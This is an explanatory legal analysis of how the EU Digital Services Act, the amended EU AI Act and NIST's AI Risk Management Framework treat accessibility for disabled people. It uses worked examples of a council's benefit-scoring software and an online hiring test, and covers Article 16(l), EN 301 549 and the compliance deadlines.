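# Accessibility, disability and transparency in the EU Digital Services Act, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

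## What the three instruments are and what accessibility means in them

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are European Union regulations. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. All three deal with automated systems and the companies and public bodies that run them, and each sets expectations about what people should be able to find out when software helps make a decision. They differ considerably in how far they go for disabled people, who may receive the right information in a form they cannot use.

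The European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It covers online intermediaries such as internet access providers, hosting companies and, above all, platforms. Platforms are services, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store what users post and spread it to the public. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulation also applies to companies based outside the EU if they offer their services to people in the EU.

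The same legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 2 covers businesses that make, import or distribute AI systems or build them into products, and organisations that use them. It also covers companies outside the EU when someone uses their system's output inside the EU. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on the system's purpose (Annex III lists uses such as hiring and public benefits) or on whether it is part of a regulated product (Annex I).

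The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are both EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. An EU directive, by contrast, requires each member state to pass its own law to give effect to it. The difference matters because the EU's main accessibility rules are in two directives, and the AI Act borrows from them.

The AI RMF has no legal force of its own. Congress told NIST to write it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes it as a voluntary resource for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Its advice is grouped under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and organisations can use the parts that suit them. Each organisation also decides how much risk to accept, within the limits of other applicable law. So a company could work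 through the whole framework, find that its product shuts out blind users, record the finding and ship the product anyway, unless some other law prevented it. According to a notice on the online edition, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

### A town council buys software

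Suppose a town council in the EU buys software that scores benefit claims for eligibility, and its caseworkers rely on the scores when deciding claims. Annex III of the AI Act covers this use, so the software is a high-risk AI system.

The company that built the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The council, not the individual caseworker, is the deployer, because it uses the software under its own authority. The woman whose claim the council scores is an affected person. Article 2 of the Act lists affected persons among those it applies to, but Article 3 does not define the term.

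A deployer can also become a provider. Osborne Clarke's text defines a provider as anyone who develops a system "or has an AI system developed" and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. If the council hires a contractor to build the scoring tool and runs it as its own system, the council is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties. A public body that commissions software may therefore unknowingly take on considerably more duties than one that buys it off the shelf.

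The Digital Services Act becomes relevant only if the claimant posts on an online platform. Suppose the council refuses her claim, she complains about it in a local group on a social network, and the network's automated filter removes the post. The network is a platform under the Act, so it must give her a statement of reasons, a notice explaining why it restricted her content. The council's claims portal is not a platform, because it does not publish what claimants submit, so the Act does not cover the refusal of her claim.

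If the same thing happened in an American county, the county could use the AI RMF to think through the purchase. NIST points out that the people a system harms are not always its direct users, which is true of benefit claimants. But the framework would give the claimant no rights.

### Transparency, explainability and accessibility

Now suppose the claimant is blind. Transparency means the council tells her that it used software, what the software is for and how well it performs. Explainability means the council can give her reasons, for example that her score fell because her declared income did not match a tax record. Accessibility means she can perceive, understand and use whatever the council sends.

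A council can disclose its software and explain its decision, yet make none of this accessible to the applicant. For example, a refusal letter might disclose the software and include a chart of the factors behind the score, but be scanned into a PDF as a single image. The applicant's screen reader, the program that reads text aloud to her, would then have no text to work with. A council can just as easily produce a web page that works perfectly with a screen reader but gives no reasons for the decision.

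NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did and what the output means to the user. Most of what a refused claimant wants to know comes under interpretability, so a vendor who promises explainability in NIST's sense may be offering an account of the system's mechanisms that is useful to engineers but not to the claimant.

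Fairness testing does not ensure accessibility either. NIST notes that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to disabled people. The scores could be equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled claimants even if anyone who cannot use a mouse is unable to complete the form on which the scores are based.

Researchers who develop AI explanation methods have mostly not checked whether disabled people can use them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that had tested AI explanations on users. The two most common methods were SHAP (33 studies) and LIME (30). Both estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and both usually show the result as a chart. Only three studies discussed accessibility, mainly colour blindness, and only one included participants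 who reported a visual impairment. The review focuses mainly on sight loss, and its search terms did not mention disability, so it may have missed work that accessibility researchers published using other terms. Even so, with only one such study in 79, a council that buys a standard explanation tool probably should not assume that anyone has tried it with a blind user.

### Two senses of "accessible"

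EU legislation uses the word "accessible" in more than one way, and only one of them has to do with disability.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems with instructions for use that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". In the example, these instructions are the manual that the software company gives the council. The requirement is about whether council staff can understand it. Recital 72, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it refers to illustrative examples, the knowledge deployers can be expected to have and a language they understand.

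In Article 50(5) of the AI Act, accessibility concerns disability. The article requires notices telling people they are dealing with an AI system to "conform to the applicable accessibility requirements". "Accessibility requirements" is a term of art in EU law and appears in the title of the directive commonly called the European Accessibility Act.

The Digital Services Act also uses "accessible" in a looser sense. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their terms in an "easily accessible" format, which in context means easy to find and open. Counting how often the word appears in these laws would therefore overstate how much they do for disabled people.

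"Accessible" in Article 13 probably does not refer to accessibility for disabled people, because the article mentions neither disability nor accessibility requirements, and the Act does so elsewhere when legislators intended that meaning. There is a case for including it, since a manual that a blind caseworker cannot open is hardly accessible to the organisation that employs her. But she probably has a better claim under Article 16(l), the Act's accessibility duty for providers of high-risk systems, or under employment law.

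### The UN Convention

The disability sense of "accessibility" comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 December 2006. Article 9, on accessibility, obliges the parties to take appropriate measures so that disabled people have access, on an equal basis with others, to buildings, transport, information and communications, including information technology, and to services open to the public.

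The Convention also requires reasonable accommodation, which means changes that a particular person needs in a particular case, so long as they do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Refusing one counts as discrimination. General Comment No. 2 (2014), from the UN committee that monitors the Convention, explains that accessibility is owed to groups before any individual asks, while accommodation is owed to an individual from the moment she needs it. For example, a council provides accessibility by making its claims portal work with screen readers. Some claimants will still need accommodation, such as a woman with a brain injury who cannot manage even a well-built form and needs a caseworker to take her through it by phone and give her an extra fortnight. A council needs to provide both because no design suits everyone.

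The EU has been a party since 21 January 2011, and every member state has ratified the Convention too. According to the recitals of the European Accessibility Act, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), the Convention is an integral part of the EU legal order and binds both the EU institutions and the member states. That sounds stronger than it is for a person with a grievance. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, in a case called *Z* (C-363/12), that the Convention's provisions depend on further measures by the parties and so do not have direct effect. Courts read EU legislation in its light, but the claimant cannot simply sue on Article 9. She needs a more specific law. (The United States signed the Convention in 2009 and never ratified it, so nothing comparable stands behind the AI RMF.)

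### What the two directives cover

The Web Accessibility Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/2102, covers the websites and mobile applications of public-sector bodies. This includes the council's claims portal and, in general, the forms and decisions that the council publishes there. The directive does not cover letters sent by post or desktop programs on caseworkers' computers.

The European Accessibility Act mostly covers consumer products and services. The products include computers and smartphones with their operating systems, payment terminals, cash machines, ticket and check-in machines, and e-readers. The services include phone and messaging services, access to audiovisual media, parts of passenger transport, consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. The requirements took effect on 28 June 2025 and apply to any company trading in the EU, wherever it is based, as Ireland's National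 Disability Authority (2026) notes. Very small businesses that provide services are exempt.

Public benefits are not on the list, partly because of how legislators chose what to include. The European Union based the directive on its power to regulate the internal market. It chose products and services that mattered to disabled people and on which member states had adopted, or seemed likely to adopt, conflicting national rules. These criteria favour things that companies sell across borders over services such as benefits offices, which disabled people may depend on but which have no cross-border market.

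Both directives also excuse an organisation from requirements that would impose a disproportionate burden. This departs from the UN committee's position that burden can limit accommodation but does not excuse a failure to provide accessibility.

So the council's portal is covered, but its scoring software, considered alone, is on neither list. This is a problem for Article 16(l) of the AI Act, which defines its accessibility duty by reference to these two directives.

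The council does have some leverage, because it is the customer. CEN-CENELEC's *A rare "triple logo" Technical Report advancing accessible ICT procurement in Europe* (2026) announced new joint guidance from the three official European standards bodies on how public buyers can write accessibility into information technology contracts. The guidance is not binding, but a clause in a signed contract binds the vendor whether or not either directive applies.

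### Four principles and how to test them

Both directives describe accessible websites and apps with the same four adjectives: perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. These come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium maintains. Each principle heads a group of specific criteria, and one from each group shows what it means for the claims portal:

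- Perceivable: an image that carries information needs a text alternative. The chart of factors behind the score must come with words that convey the same content.
- Operable: a user can do everything from a keyboard. Someone who cannot hold a mouse must still be able to attach a payslip and press "submit".
- Understandable: when the form detects a mistake, it identifies the field and describes the error in text. A red border alone is not enough.
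- Robust: the page's code gives every control a name and a role that other software can read, so that a screen reader can announce a tick-box as a tick-box and say whether it is ticked.

EN 301 549 is the European standard that turns these criteria into something a tester can check. Besides websites, it covers things such as self-service machines, mobile apps, software and digital documents, according to Antonucci Rezende (2026) in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, an article for the European Disability Forum. The version now in use, ETSI's *EN 301 549 V3.2.1* (2021), groups its web requirements under the four principles and matches them with checks in Annex C. Each check has a precondition, a procedure and a result. For text alternatives, the precondition is that the product is a web page, the procedure is to see whether the page fails the WCAG criterion on non-text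 content, and the result is a pass or a fail. According to the scope note in ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2021), which is the standard's full title, the tests are written this way so that different people who follow the procedure should get similar results.

This precision limits the standard to what testers can measure. WCAG has a criterion on reading level, but it belongs to AAA, the most demanding of three tiers, which EN 301 549 lists for information but does not require. A refusal notice in dense legal prose can therefore pass every required web test and still be too hard for a claimant with an intellectual disability to understand. The tests also do not cover the score itself, so a council's portal could pass them while the software behind it marks disabled people down.

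The standard is changing. ETSI and its partners published a new version, V4.1.1, on 2 September 2026. It moves from WCAG 2.1 to WCAG 2.2, which adds, for instance, a rule against making people enter the same information twice in one process. The basic structure stays the same. ETSI's *Draft EN 301 549 V4.1.0* (2025) kept the four principles as headings for web pages, documents and software.

Once the Commission cites the new version, V4.1.1, in the EU's Official Journal, organisations that meet the standard will have a presumption of conformity, meaning they are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Those that take another route will have to show compliance themselves. The National Disability Authority expects the citation on 16 December 2026 and says it will make the new version "legally binding", which is a little too strong. Antonucci Rezende more accurately calls standards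 voluntary unless legislation incorporates or mentions them, and adds that the Commission must check the new text against both directives before citing it. Until the Commission cites V4.1.1, the 2021 version remains the reference. That version already serves to show compliance with the Web Accessibility Directive, and the Commission asked for the revision so that the standard could do the same for the European Accessibility Act.

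The three instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Legal force | Addressee | Main transparency duty | Accessibility for disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Binding EU regulation | Online intermediaries, above all platforms | Give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content or account | Voluntary, through a code of conduct |
| AI Act | Binding EU regulation | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system; give deployers of high-risk systems usable instructions | Mandatory for high-risk systems (Article 16(l)) and for notices under Article 50 |
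| AI RMF | Voluntary US guidance | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | None; it recommends information suited to the audience | Only mentioned, in the discussion of fairness |

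## The AI Act's accessibility duty for high-risk systems

Article 16 of the AI Act lists twelve duties for providers of high-risk systems. The last, point (l), requires a provider to ensure that its system "complies with accessibility requirements in accordance with" the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. Point (l) does not specify which requirements apply or which people must be able to use the system, and commentators disagree about which high-risk systems it covers.

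### Where the Act mentions disability

Apart from Article 16(l), the main binding provisions that mention disability or accessibility requirements are these:

- Article 5(1)(b) bans certain systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to disability.
- Article 50(5) requires notices about AI to meet the applicable accessibility requirements.
- Article 60(4)(g) requires providers who try out a high-risk system on people in real-world conditions to protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
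- Article 95(2)(e) encourages voluntary codes of conduct on several subjects, one of which is accessibility for disabled people.

The recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding, mention disability more often. Recitals 32 and 54 concern bias in biometric systems, and recitals 56 to 58 concern discrimination in education, hiring and essential services such as credit. Recital 132 covers accessible notices, recital 142 covers research into AI that improves accessibility, and recital 165 covers voluntary codes. Recital 80 explains Article 16(l). Most of the other passages concern the risk that a system might assess disabled people unfairly, and far fewer address whether disabled people can use the system.

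When the Commission considers adding a new use to the high-risk list, Article 7(2)(h) requires it to assess whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position. The article gives age, knowledge and social circumstances as examples of what can make people vulnerable, but doesn't mention disability. These are only examples, so the Commission can still take disability into account.

Accessibility is mandatory for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Article 16 uses the word "shall", and a provider that breaches it risks a fine. Some published explanations of the Act conclude from Article 95(2)(e) that accessibility is voluntary, but Article 95(2) is about voluntary codes for AI systems of every kind, which can exist alongside a binding duty for some of them. The explanations are roughly right about systems that are not high-risk, which are much more numerous. If a shop uses a chatbot to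 recommend phones, the AI Act requires only that the notice about the chatbot be accessible, although the European Accessibility Act may separately cover the shop's website.

### How the duty entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did treat accessibility as voluntary. The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body of disability organisations, wrote the campaign paper *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) with eight digital-rights and civil-liberties groups. The paper found accessibility mentioned in only two places in the proposal, recital 81 and Article 69(2). Both concerned codes of conduct that providers of systems outside the high-risk category could choose to adopt, and the proposal placed no accessibility duty on providers of high-risk systems.

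The Forum wanted accessibility to be mandatory for every AI system, whatever its level of risk. It argued that an inaccessible system can endanger a disabled person's life or independence even if the system does not count as risky under the law. It gave the examples of a disabled passenger who cannot use the controls for overseeing a self-driving car, and a person who cannot operate home appliances through a smart-home system, which would not normally be high-risk. The paper suggested that the AI Act could refer to the European Accessibility Act, whose detailed requirements in Annex I the Forum thought would be easy to apply to AI.

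Legislators adopted the campaign's method of referring to the European Accessibility Act, but the final Act does so only for high-risk systems. Recital 80 was probably added during the negotiations, because an earlier version of the Act numbers it 53a, and drafters use such letters for paragraphs inserted between existing ones. It is hard to tell from the text alone how much the campaign had to do with this.

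Neither of the Forum's two examples benefits much from the result. Smart-home systems are still mostly outside the high-risk category. Cars are listed in Section B of Annex I, along with products such as aircraft, trains and ships. These products have their own safety regimes, and Article 16 does not apply to them.

### What the article and the recital require

Article 16(l) applies to the provider, usually the company that built the system. Under Article 25, a customer can become the provider by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it or changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A deployer that only uses the system as supplied has no accessibility duty under Article 16(l).

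The Act requires "the high-risk AI system" to be accessible, which probably includes the screens that caseworkers or job candidates see. The Act's definition of an AI system, based on its ability to infer outputs from inputs, might suggest the model alone, but Article 14 treats the tools through which people work with the system as part of its design. A requirement about screen readers would also make little sense for a model without an interface.

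The article does not specify whether the system must be accessible to the deployer's staff, the people it assesses, or both. *Recital 80* cites the obligations of the EU and its member states under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It calls for universal design, the practice of designing things from the start so that as many people as possible can use them, to ensure full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies". A benefit claimant or job candidate is affected by a system even if someone else operates it, so the recital covers the people assessed as well as the staff.

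The recital concludes that providers must ensure "full compliance" with accessibility requirements, "including" the two directives. They should comply by design, building the measures into the system "as much as possible". These last words concern how a provider complies and do not permit partial compliance. For example, a vendor that could have built an accessible test could not build an inaccessible one and rely on a telephone helpline instead.

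The EU's Court of Justice has held, for example in *Nilsson* (C-162/97), that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, is not binding and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. A court can therefore use Recital 80 to choose between two plausible meanings of Article 16(l), but not to add a duty that the article does not contain.

### Two readings of "in accordance with"

The article has two plausible meanings. On the broad reading, it applies the requirements in the two directives to every high-risk system. Noori (2025) takes this view in a guide to the Act for the European Disability Forum's members, writing that developers of high-risk systems will have to follow the directives' requirements and can use EN 301 549 to show that they have done so.

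On the narrow reading, the article covers only systems that the directives already cover. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the requirements apply where a system falls "within the scope of EU accessibility legislation". Its examples include self-service terminals, consumer banking, online shopping and transport booking.

Good arguments support the narrow reading. The words "in accordance with" refer to each directive as a whole, including both its scope and its technical requirements. EU legislators chose the products and services in the European Accessibility Act after long negotiation, and it would be odd for them to extend the list to police software and exam proctoring in a short clause. If they had wanted to, they could have cited only Annex I of that directive, which contains the technical requirements. Fairness also supports the narrow reading, because a company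 that faces a fine should be able to tell from the law whether a duty applies to it.

However, Article 16(l) refers to "the high-risk AI system" without qualification. It omits the word "applicable", which in Article 50(5) limits the accessibility duty for notices to requirements that apply for some other reason. The recital's concern for everyone who uses or is affected by AI also fits the broad reading much better. The narrow reading would leave large parts of the high-risk category without any accessibility duty, because many Annex III uses, including private hiring, life insurance and exam monitoring at private colleges, are on neither directive's list.

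Article 16(l) would have an effect even on the narrow reading, though supporters of the broad reading sometimes say it would then be pointless. It would let AI authorities act on systems that the directives cover. It would also bind the vendor of a council's software, whereas the Web Accessibility Directive binds only the council.

The broad reading seems better, mainly because of the contrast with Article 50(5), but it is far from certain. Commission guidance would help, but providers may not get it. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 revised the list of subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and the list now includes Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not Article 16. The Commission can still choose to cover Article 16. Hogan Lovells advises companies to test against EN 301 549 and keep records of the results, so a vendor that follows this advice may do much of what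 the broad reading requires.

### A hiring test under each reading

Suppose a software company sells an online hiring test to a private warehouse firm. Candidates drag shapes into the right order within a time limit, then answer recorded questions aloud. The system scores both parts and ranks the candidates.

Annex III lists recruitment, so the test is a high-risk system. Article 6(3) lets providers treat some Annex III systems as not high-risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't apply to any system that profiles people. The vendor's scoring of candidates on how they behave in the test is almost certainly profiling.

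On the narrow reading, Article 16(l) would require nothing of this vendor. The Web Accessibility Directive does not apply because the warehouse firm is not a public body. The European Accessibility Act does not list recruitment. Its nearest category, online shopping, covers services that lead to a consumer contract, and a job applicant is not a consumer. That Act does list the candidate's laptop and operating system, so she could have an accessible computer on which the test does not work.

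The result would probably change if a town council used the same test to recruit its staff, because the Web Accessibility Directive covers the council's websites, including material from outside suppliers that the council has paid for. Under the narrow reading, the vendor's duty would then depend on who bought the test. This is awkward because providers have to comply before they put a system on the market, when they may not know who their customers will be.

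On the broad reading, the vendor must make the test accessible whoever buys it. It would start with the directives' rules for websites and apps. For functions that the more specific rules do not address, Annex I of the European Accessibility Act has a fallback, a set of functional performance criteria. The European Union's list of them includes use without vision, without hearing, without vocal capability, with limited manipulation or strength, and with limited cognition. Each would mean something definite for the test:

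- A blind candidate needs a version of the shape puzzle that she can complete without seeing it.
- A deaf candidate needs the recorded questions as text or captions.
- A candidate who does not speak needs another way to answer, such as typing, and the scoring has to work on typed answers.
- A candidate who cannot drag objects with a mouse needs to be able to move the shapes some other way.
- A candidate with an intellectual disability needs a simpler way of working through the test.

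The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, on which EN 301 549 relies, generally require that users can turn off or extend a time limit, unless the limit is essential. The vendor will argue that its time limit is essential because speed is part of what the test measures. Whether that is true depends on the job. How fast a warehouse picker arranges shapes on a screen may have little to do with how fast she works.

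The version for the blind candidate is the hardest to design, because describing a visual puzzle in words may change what the puzzle measures. The vendor might have to use a different task instead and show that scores on the two tasks are comparable. Neither Article 16(l) nor the directives contain a method for doing this.

Even on the narrow reading, these candidates have some protection. EU employment law (Directive 2000/78/EC) requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants, such as replacing the test with an interview. But the candidate usually has to disclose her disability and ask the warehouse firm for accommodation, and the firm may be unable to change the software.

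### Whether the directives' exceptions carry over

Both directives have an exception for disproportionate burden. The European Accessibility Act also has one for changes that would fundamentally alter a product or service, which could matter for the shape puzzle. It exempts microenterprises that provide services, meaning firms with fewer than ten staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Article 16(l) has no exceptions of its own.

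On the narrow reading, the directives' exceptions also apply, because a system has to comply with each directive as it stands.

On the broad reading, the exceptions for disproportionate burden and fundamental alteration probably carry over too. Article 14 of the European Accessibility Act applies the requirements only to the extent that they cause neither, so a provider that properly relies on an exception is still acting "in accordance with" the directive. Most vendors could not easily do so. To claim a disproportionate burden, a business must compare the net cost of accessibility with its overall costs and turnover, weigh it against the likely benefit to disabled people and, in most cases, keep a record of the assessment. A company that sells one test to hundreds of employers would struggle to show that captions were a disproportionate burden.

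The microenterprise exemption is more doubtful under the AI Act, because it excuses firms by size, whatever compliance would cost them, and does not define what an accessible service is. The Act makes its own allowances for small firms. They can use simpler technical documentation, and under Article 17(2) their quality management can be proportionate to their size, but they must still provide the level of protection that the Act requires. An eight-person start-up with a high-risk hiring test must meet the same rules on data and human oversight as a larger firm, and it is hard to see why accessibility should be different. The exemption also covers only services, and a start-up that licenses its software for installation on an employer's own computers might be supplying a product instead.

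### Why a conformity assessment can miss an inaccessible system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. But this assessment does not directly cover accessibility.

The reason is the duty's location in the Act. Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15) sets requirements for the systems themselves, on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27) sets duties for providers, deployers and others. The accessibility duty, Article 16(l), is in Section 3, although it concerns a quality of the system itself. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as a process for demonstrating that a system meets the requirements in Section 2.

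Most of the associated paperwork is also limited to Section 2. The technical documentation must show that the system complies with Section 2. In the EU declaration of conformity, the provider states that the system meets Section 2 and takes responsibility for that. Under Article 16(k), an authority can ask a provider to demonstrate conformity with Section 2. Under Article 40, if a provider follows the AI Act's harmonised standards (official European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal), its system is presumed to meet Section 2.

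The vendor of the hiring test would also carry out the assessment itself, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, with no outside body, for every Annex III use except biometrics. The vendor could complete the assessment honestly, sign an accurate declaration and attach the CE marking (which shows that a product meets EU rules) to a test that blind candidates cannot start. On the broad reading, it would still be breaking the law.

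The gap is smaller for products on the European Accessibility Act's list, such as ticket machines. That directive also requires a declaration of conformity and CE marking, and under Article 47(3) of the AI Act the provider must draw up a single declaration covering all the EU laws that require one. A manufacturer that signs it for a ticket machine containing a high-risk AI system therefore also declares that the machine meets the directive's accessibility requirements.

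### What could still catch a failure before sale

The best candidate is the quality management system, the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires of every provider of a high-risk system. It must ensure "compliance with this Regulation", which means the whole Act, including Article 16(l), and it must include procedures for design, testing and validation. If Article 16(l) applied to a provider whose procedures never mentioned accessibility, its quality management system would be defective, and an assessor could see this from the documents.

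Vendors assess most Annex III systems themselves. For some regulated products, the assessor may be a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to check products. The 2026 amendment helps a little, because Article 43(3) now expressly requires an assessment of the quality management system for products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. A notified body reviewing a device maker's procedures could reasonably ask how the company tests for accessibility.

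The conformity assessment arguably covers some accessibility failures indirectly, through the risk management rules in Section 2. Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through design where feasible. A test that shuts out blind applicants threatens their right to non-discrimination, and better design can often remove the problem. But Article 9 allows residual risks that the provider judges acceptable, whereas Article 16(l) requires compliance with accessibility requirements.

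Importers could also keep an inaccessible system off the market. Before a system from outside the EU goes on sale, its importer must check for the conformity assessment, the documentation, the CE marking and the provider's EU representative. None of these checks would reveal an accessibility problem. But if the importer has good reason to think that the system breaches any part of the Act, Article 23(2) forbids it to put the system on the market. Complaints from blind users would give it such a reason. The equivalent rule for distributors, in Article 24(2), covers only breaches of Section 2.

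A customer that becomes the provider of a system, for instance by changing the system's purpose, can also use the original provider's documentation to check for accessibility failures. Article 25(2) already required the original provider to cooperate with such a customer and give it the necessary information. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes documentation "sufficient to assess compliance with the requirements laid down in Article 16", one of which is accessibility. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

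### Which standards a provider can use

EN 301 549 is the obvious standard for a provider to follow. The 2021 version was still the reference in early December 2026 because the Commission had not yet cited version 4.1.1 in the Official Journal.

The citation matters for Article 16(l) because of Article 24 of the European Accessibility Act, which the European Disability Forum highlighted in 2022. Under Article 24, a product or service that meets the directive's Annex I is presumed to meet accessibility obligations in other EU laws too. Once the new version of EN 301 549 carries a presumption of conformity with the European Accessibility Act, a provider could argue that a system meeting the standard also meets Annex I and therefore satisfies Article 16(l). The argument does not yet work because the 2021 version supports a presumption only under the Web Accessibility Directive.

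Vendors designing systems now would do better to work from the new version anyway. It incorporates WCAG 2.2, which requires that anything a user can do by dragging also be possible with simple clicks or taps, unless dragging is essential, so the hiring test's shape puzzle would fail.

Noori also recommends EN 17161, a standard on "Design for All". It sets out how an organisation should consider the widest range of users when designing, whereas EN 301 549 sets out what the finished product must do. A provider could use EN 17161 in its quality management system and test its product against EN 301 549.

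The AI Act may eventually have accessibility standards of its own. A new paragraph in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with Sections 2 and 3 together with EU product law. Section 3 includes Article 16(l), so such a standard could cover accessibility. But the request is meant to spare manufacturers duplicate work, and legislators left the presumption in Article 40(1) limited to Section 2, so it would be unwise to count on the request to produce an accessibility standard.

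### When the duty begins

Legislators originally set August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems, and Noori's 2025 guide uses that date. The 2026 amendment postponed it, along with the date for AI in regulated products.

| System | When Article 16(l) starts to apply |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system, such as a hiring test | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI system in an Annex I (Section A) product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
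| Older system whose design does not change significantly | Never, unless public authorities are its intended users |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The first reason does not fit accessibility very well, since a version of EN 301 549 has existed since 2014. Legislators postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 together, including Article 16(l).

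According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) applies to a type and model of system. If the provider lawfully sold or supplied one unit before the start date, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A vendor that launches its hiring test in November 2027 could therefore still be selling an inaccessible version to new employers in 2032. The recital is written for physical products, and it is unclear how it applies to online software, which has no separate units and may change every week.

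The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the system's purpose. This raises the same problem as conformity assessment. If the vendor redesigns the test's screens and keyboard users can no longer complete it, the redesign might not affect compliance with Section 2 or alter the test's purpose, and the test would then remain exempt. A court might well reject that result, because a significant design change, in the ordinary meaning of the words, would include a new interface.

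The rule is stricter for systems intended for use by public authorities: providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not changed. If a town council bought benefit-scoring software in 2026, the vendor has until that date to meet Article 16(l). The council's claims portal has no such grace period, because the Web Accessibility Directive already applies to it.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

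The amendment left the wording of Article 16(l) alone, but it changed the duty's reach in other ways.

A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for AI in regulated products, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The accessibility duty is in Article 16, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove it. According to recital 5, the aim is to reduce duplicate work without lowering protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

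The drafters may have left Article 16 off the list because much of it refers to duties that other articles set out in full, and not as a deliberate decision about accessibility. Article 17 is on the list, so the Commission could limit the quality management rules, which are the ones most likely to catch an accessibility failure before sale. It could do so only where product law requires something equivalent, but product laws on quality management tend to focus on safety.

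The amendment also narrowed the high-risk category. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger someone. If a system is no longer high-risk for this reason, its provider no longer has an accessibility duty under Article 16(l).

The duty no longer applies to machinery at all, because the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already included cars and aircraft. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 16 is again missing, and this time the omission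 has a practical effect, because nothing requires the Commission to include accessibility in the new requirements.

Most machinery is industrial, and the European Accessibility Act does not cover it, so the move makes little difference on the narrow reading of Article 16(l). On the broad reading, the move removes a duty that would have helped a factory worker with low vision read warnings on a robot's control panel. The duty would also have helped some people at home, because stairlifts generally count as machinery under EU law. The maker of a stairlift that uses machine learning to detect obstacles will have no duty under the AI Act to make its controls accessible.

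## What the AI Act requires people to be told, and in what form

Article 16(l) concerns the high-risk system itself. Other parts of the AI Act concern information about AI systems, which providers give to deployers and deployers give to workers and affected persons. Only some of this information has to meet accessibility requirements, and the difference has little to do with how much the information matters to the person receiving it.

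### From the vendor to the council

Under Article 13, a company that sells benefit-scoring software to a town council must supply instructions for use. In Osborne Clarke's text, the instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger fundamental rights, and the measures that let staff oversee the system.

Some of the other contents could help disabled claimants, but they are required only in some cases. "When appropriate", the vendor must report how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom the council will use it. "Where applicable", the vendor must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output, and tell the council how to interpret outputs.

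Many people claim benefits because of a disability, so information about a system's performance for disabled claimants is probably always appropriate. But Article 13 doesn't prescribe a test. A vendor that has never compared its scores for disabled and non-disabled claimants has no figure to give, and may argue that none was appropriate.

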